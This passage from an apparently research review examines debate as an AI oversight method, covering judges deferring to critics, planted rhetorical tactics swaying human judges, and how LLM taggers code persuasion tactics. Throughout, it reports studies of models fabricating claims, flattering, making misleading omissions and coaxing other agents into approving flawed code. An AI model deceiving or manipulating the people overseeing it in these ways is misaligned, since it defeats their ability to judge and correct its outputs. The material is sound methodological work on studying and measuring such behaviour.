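| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% |

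The last column is the sum of the critic's wrong endorsements and wrong objections. In every row, the judge's error rate in debate is within 3.4 points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic's position without checking anything would have improved on consultancy by 8 to 10 points in the first three rows and gained nothing in the last two. The critic's lack of an advantage is therefore enough to explain the null results.

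When gpt-oss's verification fell from 82% to 31%, its error rate went from 18.1% to 16.9%. If checking had been keeping errors down, the rate should have risen. The critic's help may have made up for the lost checking, but a simpler explanation is that the judge replaced its own work with the opinion of a critic that was about as reliable.

Weaker models may verify less and gain less from debate. In an earlier version of their post about the work, Elasky and colleagues noted that the least capable judges were less likely to verify and made more reasoning errors when they did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which included 507 human participants, found that in most settings weaker models did not make gains comparable to those of humans, and that debate could make these models less accurate.

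This explanation fits the two smaller Qwen judges well but not gpt-oss, which had the lowest error rate of the three code judges when it saw only the solution. General weakness also can't explain why gpt-oss verified most solutions without a critic but few with one. It evidently could check programs, but did so less often when it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

The researchers also ran two experiments that changed the judge but not the debates. They replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with a copy of the model that had played the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. A more capable judge helped little once the critic had spoken, as one would expect if the verdict mostly followed the critic. But the new judge was the same model as the critic, so it may instead have missed the same errors.

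In the other experiment, they removed the parts of the prompt that told the judge to trace an example for itself and distrust the proposer's defence. The original Qwen judge's macro-F1 rose to 0.774 in consultancy and 0.847 in debate, though it should have fallen if more checking leads to better verdicts. Transcripts from the original prompt suggest that the demand for independent verification may have encouraged the judge to invent problems. In one, both debaters correctly accepted a program, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible.

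The shorter prompt made gpt-oss worse in every format, but the share of its debate verdicts that were formatted readably also fell from over 99% to 87%, which could explain part of the decline. The paper gives no verification rates for the shorter prompt, so it is unclear whether either judge checked less.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their post and added mathematics problems. On these, gpt-oss scored higher with debate (macro-F1 0.746) than with consultancy (0.682), so its failure to gain on code was not a fixed trait of the model. But it scored 0.750 with the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm done by hearing one side. The post gives no verification rates for mathematics.

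In the rewritten post, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, so some of this drop would occur even if the judge ignored them. Still, the researchers now think the judges are "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify.

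That differs greatly from the paper's account of judges who check claims, and it includes the judge with a verification rate of 98%. Both can be true if the tag records only that a judge wrote out a derivation, since a model can write one that supports the critic's position without using it to reach the verdict. The tag could also miss checking that a judge did in reasoning absent from the saved transcript.

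Another commenter pointed out that every pairing used related models, which may share blind spots. A critic from another model family could help to separate the explanations. If a much better critic improved gpt-oss's verdicts while gpt-oss's verification rate stayed low, low verification would not have been holding it back. If the verdicts did not improve, the paper's original explanation would look much stronger.

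The forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment that varied how many of the debaters' claims the judge could check. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated questions about fictional worlds whose descriptions the judge could not see. The judge could submit a few factual claims to another model, which had the description and was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates without checks and 9.4% with two. With a weaker judge, the figure rose from 18.6% to 26.1%.

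The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them, to find out why. These debates isolate the errors that checking may have introduced, which the 24 failures from 2024 could not do for debate. In about 60% of the stronger judge's cases, the fact-checking model had wrongly rejected a broadly true statement by the honest debater. For instance, a text said that a penalty had been paid but not whether anyone disputed it, and the model answered "no" when asked if the text said it was paid without dispute. In about 80% of the weaker judge's cases, the dishonest debater had said something true but irrelevant, and the judge took the fact-checking model's confirmation of it as support for the wrong answer. With 20 checks allowed, the stronger judge got all 39 debates in that test right.

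## The 2026 detective-story experiment: planted tactics and coded explanations

Counting tags in finished debates cannot show whether a tactic changes verdicts. If a tactic is common in debates that judges got wrong, it may have misled them, or dishonest debaters may use it more on hard questions, where judges make more errors anyway. To avoid this problem, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues planted tactics in the debates they studied for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had language models write 68 debates about detective stories, chose which debater would use which tactic, and analysed the verdicts of 369 people who each judged one debate.

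### Building the debates

The four stories are short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. The honest debater accuses the real culprit. The dishonest debater accuses whichever innocent suspect readers of a mystery website had found most plausible. Both debaters know the whole story, but the judge sees only the debate. Each debater first recounts the facts that suit its side, then makes its accusation, and finally rebuts the other debater's accusation. Debaters may interpret the facts differently but may not invent any, so the tactics don't include outright lies.

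The researchers began with one clean debate per story. To plant a tactic, they had a model rewrite one debater's accusation and rebuttal, and left everything else unchanged.

| Tactic | What the manipulated debater does |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treats one point from early in the debate as the standard against which to weigh all later evidence |
| Fallacies | Relies on one of seven flawed forms of argument, such as a straw man or a false dilemma |
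| Jargon | Describes ordinary evidence in legal, forensic or technical terms |
| Verbosity | Makes a longer case by adding a second reason |

They made two versions of each tactic on each side of each story, or 64 manipulated debates, plus the four clean ones.

In the verbosity condition, the accusation grows from three sentences to five because the debater gives a second reason with its own facts. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

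Leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged makes the comparison cleaner, but the opponent never points out a fallacy or puts the jargon into plain words. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, debaters are supposed to expose each other's flaws this way. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can sway judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but their opponents had a turn to speak without any chance to react to the tactic.

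### Separating effect from frequency

The researchers planted each tactic in 16 of the 68 debates, so its frequency is not evidence of what debaters tend to do. But planting the tactics let the researchers compare verdicts on debates that differed mainly in the tactic. Every tactic appeared equally often on both sides of every story, so a hard story could not make one tactic look more effective than another.

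Researchers can instead tag tactics that models choose for themselves. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. In their game, one model plays a prosecutor who tries to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict, with no opposing debater. The cases come from the records of London's Old Bailey. The researchers also used the model that played the juror to check each exchange for 42 tactics.

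Wei and colleagues measured each tactic's frequency and effect separately. When they trained prosecutors to persuade a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. To estimate effects, they correlated each tag with the juror's final belief in the defendant's guilt. Because some cases have stronger evidence, they first removed the average differences between cases, as well as those between combinations of model and prompt. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change their belief, and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, but so did legitimate tactics such as appeals to logic.

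This adjustment stops an easy case from making a tactic look effective. But the prosecutor may still use a tactic mainly in exchanges that are already going well, and the correlation would then overstate its effect. Planting the tactic avoids this problem because the experimenter decides in advance who uses it. But planting cannot show which tactics debaters would choose themselves, and the tactics they use most may not be the ones with the most effect.

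### What the tactics did to verdicts

Judges chose debater A, who always spoke first, in 66.9% of debates with a tactic planted on A's side and 49.7% of those with one planted on B's side. Liu and colleagues report half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the tactics had no effect, a shift this large would occur by chance about one time in 500.

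Halving the difference assumes that the tactics help both debaters equally, which the clean debates give some reason to doubt. Judges chose A in 70.8% of clean debates, so A did slightly worse with a tactic than without one, while B did 21 points better. The tactics may have helped only B, the second speaker. But there were only 72 verdicts on clean debates, and if the tactics did help both debaters equally, chance would still produce a mismatch this large about one time in 20.

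The first speaker also seemed to have an advantage. In clean debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 32% when the dishonest debater did. But the honest debater opened every debate about the quarterback and the necklace, and the dishonest debater opened every debate about the briefcase and the trophy, so the quarterback and necklace stories may just have been easier. Two other results suggest they weren't. Among the website's readers, who had the full stories, the share of accusations that named the culprit was highest for the trophy mystery. Six language models that judged the clean debates were also right more often about the briefcase and trophy (8 of 12 verdicts) than about the other two stories (5 of 12).

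People were right in about 51% of debates, with or without planted tactics, which is no better than chance. The tactics changed verdicts without lowering accuracy because they helped the honest debater as often as the dishonest one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who have little idea which side is right may be unusually easy to sway, so the tactics could change verdicts less in debates that give judges more evidence.

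### Screening by model judges

Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on the same six models. They compared each model's verdicts on the clean and manipulated versions, and kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they regenerated it. They do not report how many versions they discarded. In 38 of the 64 debates they kept, only one model had switched.

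The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to selected examples of the tactics, and typical examples may have less effect. Selecting examples this way is reasonable for testing whether judges are vulnerable, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. But it doesn't establish whether the tactics themselves caused the shift. Every rewrite changes a speech in many small ways, and keeping only rewrites that sway a model would favour persuasive ones even if the instructions had mentioned no tactic. The researchers could have checked this by rewriting some speeches in a plain style and screening them the same way.

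Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in a different experiment, reported in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. Some answers came with a plain justification and others with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. Plain justifications lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and persuasive arguments lowered it by 12.5. A technique's effect did not correlate with how rhetorical it seemed to model raters, and the most effective techniques differed considerably between judges. The judges saw no opposing argument, and people may respond differently. Still, the result shows that adding a named tactic can change verdicts for reasons that have little to do with the tactic.

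### No winner among the four

The results for single tactics all point towards the manipulated side, but none is statistically significant.

| Tactic | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

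Verbosity comes close to statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.052, but correcting for testing four tactics raises this to 0.21. The order of the rows in the table means very little, because the top and bottom rows differ by only 4 points and each estimate has a standard error of more than 5. A test for any difference among the four tactics gave a p-value of 0.96.

The experiment was too small to be conclusive. It would have needed about 250 judges per tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points. The screening may also have made the tactics look more alike than they are, since all four had to pass the same test. In the debates that passed, the six models switched sides 26 times for anchoring, 25 for verbosity, and 23 each for fallacies and jargon.

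### Judges as untrained coders

After giving a verdict, each judge rated how noticeable biased debating had been. Those who noticed any then said which side seemed more biased and chose the best description of each side from a list with one line for each tactic, plus "no significant bias" and "unsure". The judges were in effect untrained coders with a very short codebook. The researchers knew which tactics they had planted, so they could check the judges' answers against them, which people who code ordinary debates can't do.

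| Planted tactic | Reported any bias | Named the right side | Named the right side and tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | – |
| Anchoring | 57% | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacies | 54% | 24% | 8% |
| Jargon | 49% | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 61% | 35% | 21% |
| All four | 55% | 30% | 11% |

Judges reported bias nearly as often in clean debates as in manipulated ones, and the difference of about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A judge who picked a side and one of the four tactics at random would get both right one time in eight. Among judges who reported bias, 18 of 120 (about one in seven) got both right in debates with anchoring, fallacies or jargon, compared with 15 of 44 (about one in three) in debates with verbosity.

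All four tactics were equally common, but someone who saw only the correct labels would conclude that verbosity was more than twice as common as any other. A count of tags can therefore reflect how easy each tactic is to recognise. The questionnaire's wording probably contributed to the difference. Its description of verbosity is fairly plain, but its description of fallacies mentions only a recurring "reasoning shortcut", and its description of anchoring refers to a "grounded reference frame". Judges may also have been more inclined to choose verbosity regardless of what they read, and the paper does not show which labels they chose for clean debates.

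Other experiments have found similarly low rates of detection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people's accuracy at detecting that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products was 17.9%, and 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide it. Emotional framing can also make labelling harder. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people's scores for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5% in relative terms when a language model added such framing to arguments.

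Judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the tactic may have protected them from it, but judges answered the questions about bias after their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased. The judges who spotted the manipulation were about as accurate as the rest (52% against 51%). Discounting the manipulated argument wouldn't be expected to improve accuracy, because half the time it was the honest debater's.

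### Coding 242 explanations

Judges could also explain their verdicts in writing, before seeing any question about bias. Liu and colleagues analysed 242 of these explanations. They drew up a set of codes after reading the first dozen and added a code whenever they met a clearly new type of reasoning. Two researchers then independently gave every explanation a main code for the judge's reasoning, an optional second one, and one code in each of three other categories.

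| Category | Codes, with final counts | Agreement before meeting | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Opportunity 92, physical evidence 56, suspicious behaviour 38, quality of the arguments 17, hunch 17, motive or character 11, inconsistency 9, personal circumstances 2 | 80% | 0.74 |
| Bias allusion | None 206, flaw in reasoning 21, direct mention of a bias 13 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Task frame | Decides the case 155, looks for clues not in the story 46, decides the case and assesses the arguments 28, assesses only the arguments 13 | 70% | 0.44 |
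| Hedging | None 199, expresses uncertainty 42 | 81% | 0.34 |

The researchers published only percent agreement. The kappas are estimates that assume each coder used every code as often as it appears in the final counts.

Coders agreed on 80% of explanations for both reasoning and bias allusion, but the kappas are very different. The reasoning codes are spread widely enough that coders would agree by chance on only about 24% of explanations. For bias allusion, 86% of the final codes are "none", so coders would agree by chance on about 75%, and 80% is only slightly better than that.

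The estimate for bias allusion is rough. Agreement of 80% means the coders disagreed on about 48 explanations, and at least one coder must have seen an allusion in each. Only 34 explanations have an allusion in the final coding, so the coders must have dropped at least a dozen that one of them had marked. If they originally marked more allusions than the final counts show, chance agreement was lower and kappa higher. For instance, kappa would be about 0.41 if each coder had marked an allusion in 20% of explanations instead of 14%, which is still well below Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.67.

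The two coders then held a consensus meeting on the explanations they had coded differently. They resolved every disagreement about reasoning and bias allusion, though for reasoning they now counted a match on either the main or the second code as agreement. Agreement rose to 84% for task frame and 88% for hedging.

Coders can correct slips in such a meeting and settle on a single set of codes to analyse. But the higher figures do not show that the codebook is reliable, because the coders had heard each other's arguments. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, whose guidelines Liu and colleagues cite, distinguish agreement reached through discussion from the reliability of independent coding. They consider a reliability statistic unnecessary when codes are only a step towards finding themes, but see a strong case for one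 when findings depend on how often codes occur. They also say percent agreement alone is not acceptable.

Many researchers don't follow this advice. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 papers on how people use computers, mostly interview and observation studies, and found that 139 described some way of reaching agreement. Only 32 reported a measure of reliability, and six of those gave only a percentage.

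The codes for bias allusion help show whether judges can explain what swayed them. In manipulated debates, 162 of 194 coded explanations contained no allusion to a bias or a flaw in reasoning. One judge who preferred the verbose side cited its mention of a suspect's large coat pockets and wrote nothing about the length of its argument. Khan and colleagues used judges' explanations to find the causes of wrong verdicts, but an explanation like this one would not have helped them identify the tactic.

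Liu and colleagues also found that judges who mentioned a flaw in reasoning sided with the manipulated debater less often (9 of 19) than those who alluded to nothing (104 of 162). This comparison is weak evidence because the first group is small and agreement about which explanations belong in it was low.

### Physical evidence and four unequal stories

Judges whose reasoning was coded as relying mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for all others. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but they caution that judges mostly cited it in the easier stories.

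| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Briefcase and trophy | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

The briefcase and trophy stories lower the average for judges who cited other kinds of reasoning but hardly affect the average for those who cited physical evidence. Without these two stories, the gap shrinks from 31 points to 16, with 77% right among judges who cited physical evidence and 61% among the rest. All of the remaining advantage comes from the necklace story, since judges who cited physical evidence in the quarterback story did slightly worse than the others.

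In the necklace story, the culprit's high heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet. A judge who cited the heel marks was already pointing to the culprit, so the physical-evidence code largely restates the verdict. The large pockets in the innocent colonel's coat are physical too, but the coders filed explanations that relied on them under opportunity, because the judges had argued that he could have hidden the necklace there. Only 2 of the 13 judges with the opportunity code in this story were right. If the coders had counted all 13 as citing physical evidence, the accuracy of judges with that code across the four stories would have fallen from 77% to 65%.

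## Tagging tactics with language models and checking the tags against people

Two people can code 242 explanations by hand, but a study with thousands of transcripts usually needs a tagger, a language model that applies the codebook. Debate researchers have rarely checked their taggers against human coders, and Elasky and colleagues did not.

The best-measured tagging comes instead from 2026 studies of persuasion and of conversations between AI agents. These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because one speaker argues for an assigned position, which may be wrong, and a person or another model decides whether to accept it. Many of the categories carry over to debates, as do the ways of checking them, but the error rates may not, because a debate also has an opponent. For example, a tagger might just repeat an opponent's accusation that a speaker dodged a question.

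### From 50 strategies to 14 categories

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, spending up to five minutes on each. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for, right or wrong. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The experiments produced 3,563 conversations.

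The team built its codebook and tagger in stages:

1. They read sample conversations and listed 50 candidate strategies.
2. Two of the researchers independently coded 141 conversations from the third experiment for all 50. Six configurations of GPT-5.2 coded the same conversations, and their majority vote helped to guide revisions.
3. The team dropped three strategies that neither person had marked, and one conversation that some of the configurations had failed to process.
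4. They kept the strategies with adequate agreement and merged related ones. This left 25 strategies in 14 categories, and a category counted as present if any of its strategies was.
5. They compared several prompts and models with the human codes, chose GPT-5.5, and ran it on every conversation.

Merging similar tags into one category raises agreement when two coders notice the same thing but tag it differently. It also combines the false positives from each tag. If a tagger wrongly applied each of five strategy tags to 5% of conversations, independently, it would wrongly apply the merged category to about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵).

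The table shows agreement for nine of the 14 categories. Jones and colleagues published kappa for the two people and Krippendorff's alpha for the two people and the tagger together. With three coders, alpha is roughly the average of the three pairwise agreements, so (3 × alpha − kappa) / 2 gives a rough estimate of the tagger's average agreement with the two people. The estimate assumes all three used the tag about equally often.

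| Category | Kappa, two people | Alpha, with tagger | Estimated agreement, tagger and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant opens with a question | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Advisor makes false statements | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Advisor acknowledges the participant's point before correcting it | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Advisor asks about the participant's life | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Participant disagrees | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
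| Advisor appeals to authority | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Advisor flatters the participant | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Advisor concedes | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Advisor makes misleading statements | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Agreement between the two people reached Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.67 in only four of the 14 categories. Even these figures probably overstate agreement a little, because the team used the same 140 conversations to choose the strategies, pick the tagger and measure agreement.

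Jones and colleagues say the tagger agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The estimates support this for most categories, but the tagger did clearly worse on acknowledgement. Acknowledgement was also the advisors' most common tactic. It appeared in 52% of conversations and false statements in 51%, so a slightly stricter tagger would have reversed their order.

Concessions were rare, so kappa was only 0.48 even though the two people agreed on 96% of conversations. Checking this tag also showed that some advisors had never argued for their assigned answer. The concession tag covered only explicit reversals, so it caught about a third of these cases, and the team added another tag for the rest. Debate researchers could use both tags, since Claude 3 Opus sometimes switched sides in the New York code debates.

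All 140 conversations had GPT-4.5 as the advisor, so the tagger's accuracy on GPT-5 and on people is unknown. On the same questions, the tagger found flattery in 40% of GPT-4.5's conversations and 8% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may well flatter less, but it may also flatter in ways that the tagger misses.

### Why misleading statements are hard to code

Coders agreed least about misleading statements, with a kappa of 0.36. This is probably not because such statements were rare, since the tagger found them in 37% of the conversations with a model as advisor. If each coder marked 37% of the 140 conversations, that kappa would mean that both marked the same 31 or so, and each marked about 21 that the other did not.

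False statements were much easier to tag, with a kappa of 0.76, because a coder can compare them with the facts. The category also includes restating the assigned answer when it is wrong, which a dishonest advisor can hardly avoid. The tagger found false statements in 94% of conversations where a model argued for a wrong answer and in 7% of those where it argued for a right one. In a debate, this tag would mostly show which debater was dishonest, which the researchers already know.

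A misleading statement can be entirely true, so the coder has to decide what it implies, whether the listener would draw that conclusion, and what a fair speaker would have added. An omission leaves no words to point to. One example in the tagger's prompt is an advisor who mentions the Coriolis effect, by which the Earth's rotation deflects moving fluids, without adding that it is negligible beside other factors. Only a coder who knows some physics would notice the omission. The tags are also hard to tell apart. The prompt lists "That's a common misconception" under misdirection, one of the strategies in the misleading category, and "that's a common thought" under acknowledgement.

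Only flattery and misleading statements predicted an advisor's success after the researchers accounted for the other tags. But the tagger had read each conversation to the end, and a statement may look more misleading once someone has fallen for it. When the researchers tagged only the advisor's opening message, flattery still predicted success, but misleading statements did not.

Some teams leave such categories out. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that try to persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, did not tag strategic omission or technically true but misleading statements. Its tagger counted a claim as false only if the source documents contradicted it. This rule made the tag easier to check but missed a successful tactic. When one agent asked another to approve flawed code, most approvals won without a tagged false claim relied partly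 on the first agent's claims about deployment details it had no way of knowing, such as which traffic a load balancer admits. The tagger did not count these claims as false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

People may agree more easily on whether a response is deceptive than on how it deceives. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 600 model responses as deceptive or not, and kappa was 0.84. The material was different, so the contrast with 0.36 is only suggestive.

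To make omissions visible, the *DECOR* tagger first lists the facts in the source material and weights each from 1 to 3 by importance. It then scores how each fact is treated, from 0 to 1, for omission, fabrication, evasion and obscurity, and gives textual evidence. A tagger for debates could likewise list the facts in a hidden story before looking for what the dishonest debater left out.

But a reader who looks only at the total score could miss a deceptive omission. *DECOR* averages the four scores for each fact, so a fact that is left out completely gets only 0.25 if its other three scores are zero. The total is the weighted average across facts. Suppose the one decisive fact has a weight of 3 and all the others have a combined weight of 6. A response that omits the decisive fact and is otherwise honest scores 3 × 0.25 / 9, or about 0.08 out of 1.

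### When people agree with the tagger more than with each other

In three of the five settings that Smith and colleagues used, one agent asks another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. In a fourth, two agents negotiate a meeting time. Claude Sonnet 5 tagged the transcripts from all four. To check its tags, the researchers hired 247 people through Prolific, a recruitment site, to rate 300 transcripts, 53 of which had two raters each.

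The raters first answered up to four yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the first agent had made a threat. They then saw the tagger's more detailed findings, each with a quote and a label, and marked each label correct or incorrect.

| | Tagger and person agree | Kappa | Two people agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 75% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.27 |
| Tagger's findings | 81% | – | 76% | 0.14 |

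People agreed with the tagger more often than with each other. When two raters gave the same answer, they sided with the tagger 91% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the tagger was better than the people, and a simple model supports this for the yes-or-no questions. Suppose each rater is right with probability a, the tagger is right with probability s, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

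a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68, which gives a = 0.80

A rater and the tagger agree under the same conditions, so

a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) = 0.75, which gives s = 0.92

This model predicts that when two raters agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer will match the tagger's 87% of the time. The actual figure was 84%.

The conclusion depends on the errors being independent. If a forceful tone makes both people and the tagger see a threat where there is none, they will agree more without being more accurate. The model also assumes that every question has a right answer, but the disagreements suggest that many don't. The researchers read 48 disagreements, favouring cases where both raters had rejected the tagger's label. Twelve were clear errors by the tagger, and almost all of the other 36 came from ambiguity in the codebook.

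One yes-or-no question was whether the first agent had offered to change its proposal. The tagger followed the literal wording and counted an offer made at any point, but people stopped counting offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal. For some persuasion techniques, the codebook's examples were broader than its definitions, and the tagger tended to follow the examples while people tended to follow the definitions. A clearer codebook might have fixed both problems, but more accurate coders would not have fixed either.

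In the second part of the check, raters saw only what the tagger had found, so they could reject its findings but could not report tactics it had missed. The 81% is therefore an estimate of the share of findings that were right, not of the share of tactics the tagger found. Seeing the tagger's label first may also have made raters more inclined to accept it. Their kappa was low (0.14) partly because they answered "correct" so often that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

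The team separately audited 104 transcripts and found that 23% of the tagger's false-claim labels were wrong. They identified five common kinds of mistake, such as treating an agent's accurate report of a tool's output as a false claim, and removed all labels of those kinds, 5,843 of 91,114. If the audited transcripts were typical, about 21,000 of the original labels were wrong. The removal would then have eliminated little more than a quarter of the wrong labels, and about 18% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

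Smith and colleagues also found some of the false claims that the tagger had missed by asking the first agent, after each conversation, whether it had said anything it believed was false. In 2,768 transcripts, the agent admitted to a falsehood although the tagger had found none. A recheck found that 795 of these admissions named a verifiably false statement. Debate researchers could question a dishonest debater in the same way, but they could not rely on its answers. In transcripts with a detected false claim, the rate at which agents admitted to one ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

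### Perfect agreement on one or two examples

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where chatbots steered people towards sponsored books, two researchers coded 75 of the chatbots' book descriptions for 11 strategies. Their average kappa was 0.87. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they measured agreement on material that had not been used to develop the codebook.

Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then coded the same descriptions, and a tag counted only if all three applied it. The researchers compared these tags with the ones both people had applied. Precision is the share of the models' tags that the people had also applied, and recall is the share of the people's tags that the models found. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages and agreement figures.

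| Strategy | Tagged by both people | Tagged by all three models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats or warnings about a book ("active hedging") | 22 | 29 | 76% | 100% |
| Unverifiable praise presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Unverifiable criticism presented as fact | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| Provably false praise | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sponsorship presented as a sign of quality | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
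| Provably false criticism | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The perfect scores for false praise and sponsorship come from three descriptions in total. The models found both examples of false praise, but with only two examples, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 34% to 100%, so the models could be missing most of the false praise in the full set.

Nobody found any provably false criticism in the 75 descriptions. The paper's table correctly leaves kappa undefined for this category, but the main text lists it among the strategies with a kappa of 1.00. The table also gives an alpha of 1.00, which should be undefined too because observed and expected disagreement are both zero. The true rate could still be up to about 4%. In a collection this large, that could mean hundreds of descriptions with false criticism, and there is no evidence that the models would find them.

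Requiring three models to agree removes many false alarms but also loses some real examples. If each model found 90% of the real examples and their errors were independent, all three would agree on 0.9³, or 73%, of them. Models often make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement usually removes fewer false alarms and loses fewer real examples than it would if their errors were independent.

Measured precision also depends on whether a tag from one person is enough or both people must agree. The models applied the active-hedging tag to seven descriptions that the two people had not both tagged, so all seven counted as errors. The published agreement figures are possible only if one of the two people had tagged six of the seven. If a tag from either person had been enough, precision would have been 97% instead of 76%.

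### Better reference labels

Human codes are an even weaker reference when models help produce them. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) is closer to debate than the persuasion studies because it codes replies to personal attacks, including 97 exchanges from US presidential debates. A reply could contradict the attack, challenge its relevance, or attack the opponent's character in return. One expert and two models coded the replies, and the expert's agreement with the two models was kappa 0.62 and 0.63. A majority vote and human oversight settled disagreements, so the two models could outvote the expert unless someone intervened. Because there was no second expert, it is unclear how far people would agree with each other.

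Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by telling speakers which tactics to use, as Liu and colleagues did, but they have to check that the speakers followed the instructions. Smith and colleagues told some agents to persuade without making anything up, and their tagger still found a false claim in 57% of those transcripts.

Experts can also provide a reference by marking errors in an argument before anyone debates it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long answers to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or identified its specific errors. Most debate datasets record only whether an answer is right, so a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full credit. When the errors are marked, a coder can check whether the honest debater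 found the real flaw and whether the judge's decision relied on it.

These labels would also make some misleading tactics easier to code. If experts have already found an error in the third step of a solution, a coder can look for attempts to steer the judge away from that step, without having to decide what an ideal debater would have mentioned. Recchia and colleagues also raise the question of whether judges who do worse on harder questions are struggling to follow the debate, or whether debaters on both sides are relying more on specious arguments. Comparing the debaters' objections with the known flaws could distinguish these explanations, which accuracy alone cannot do.

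Even with expert labels, researchers still need a codebook for tactics. The labels describe what is wrong with an answer, but tactics such as flattery, evasion and false claims about the opponent happen in the debate.

### A tagging procedure

Each of the three tagging studies did part of the job well. *Commercial Persuasion* has the most precise codebook and reports error rates for each strategy, Smith and colleagues required quotes and audited them, and Jones and colleagues looked for strategies that their categories had missed. A procedure for debates could combine these strengths:

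1. Write the codebook as a prompt. Give each tag a definition, examples, and rules for when to apply it and when not to. In *Commercial Persuasion*, for instance, a book's rating counts as "social proof" if the chatbot uses it as a reason to read the book, but not if the chatbot merely reports it. Make sure that the examples are no broader than the definition.
2. Give the tagger the material it needs to check facts, such as the story. When coding tactics, hide the verdict and, where possible, which debater is honest.
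3. Require an exact quote and a short reason for every tag. Software can confirm that the quote is in the transcript, much as Khan and colleagues' program checked debaters' quotes against the story. For an omission, the tagger can quote the missing fact from the source.
4. Revise the prompt on one batch of transcripts and then freeze it.
5. Draw a fresh random sample and have at least two people code it independently, without seeing the tagger's labels. Record their agreement before they discuss any differences.
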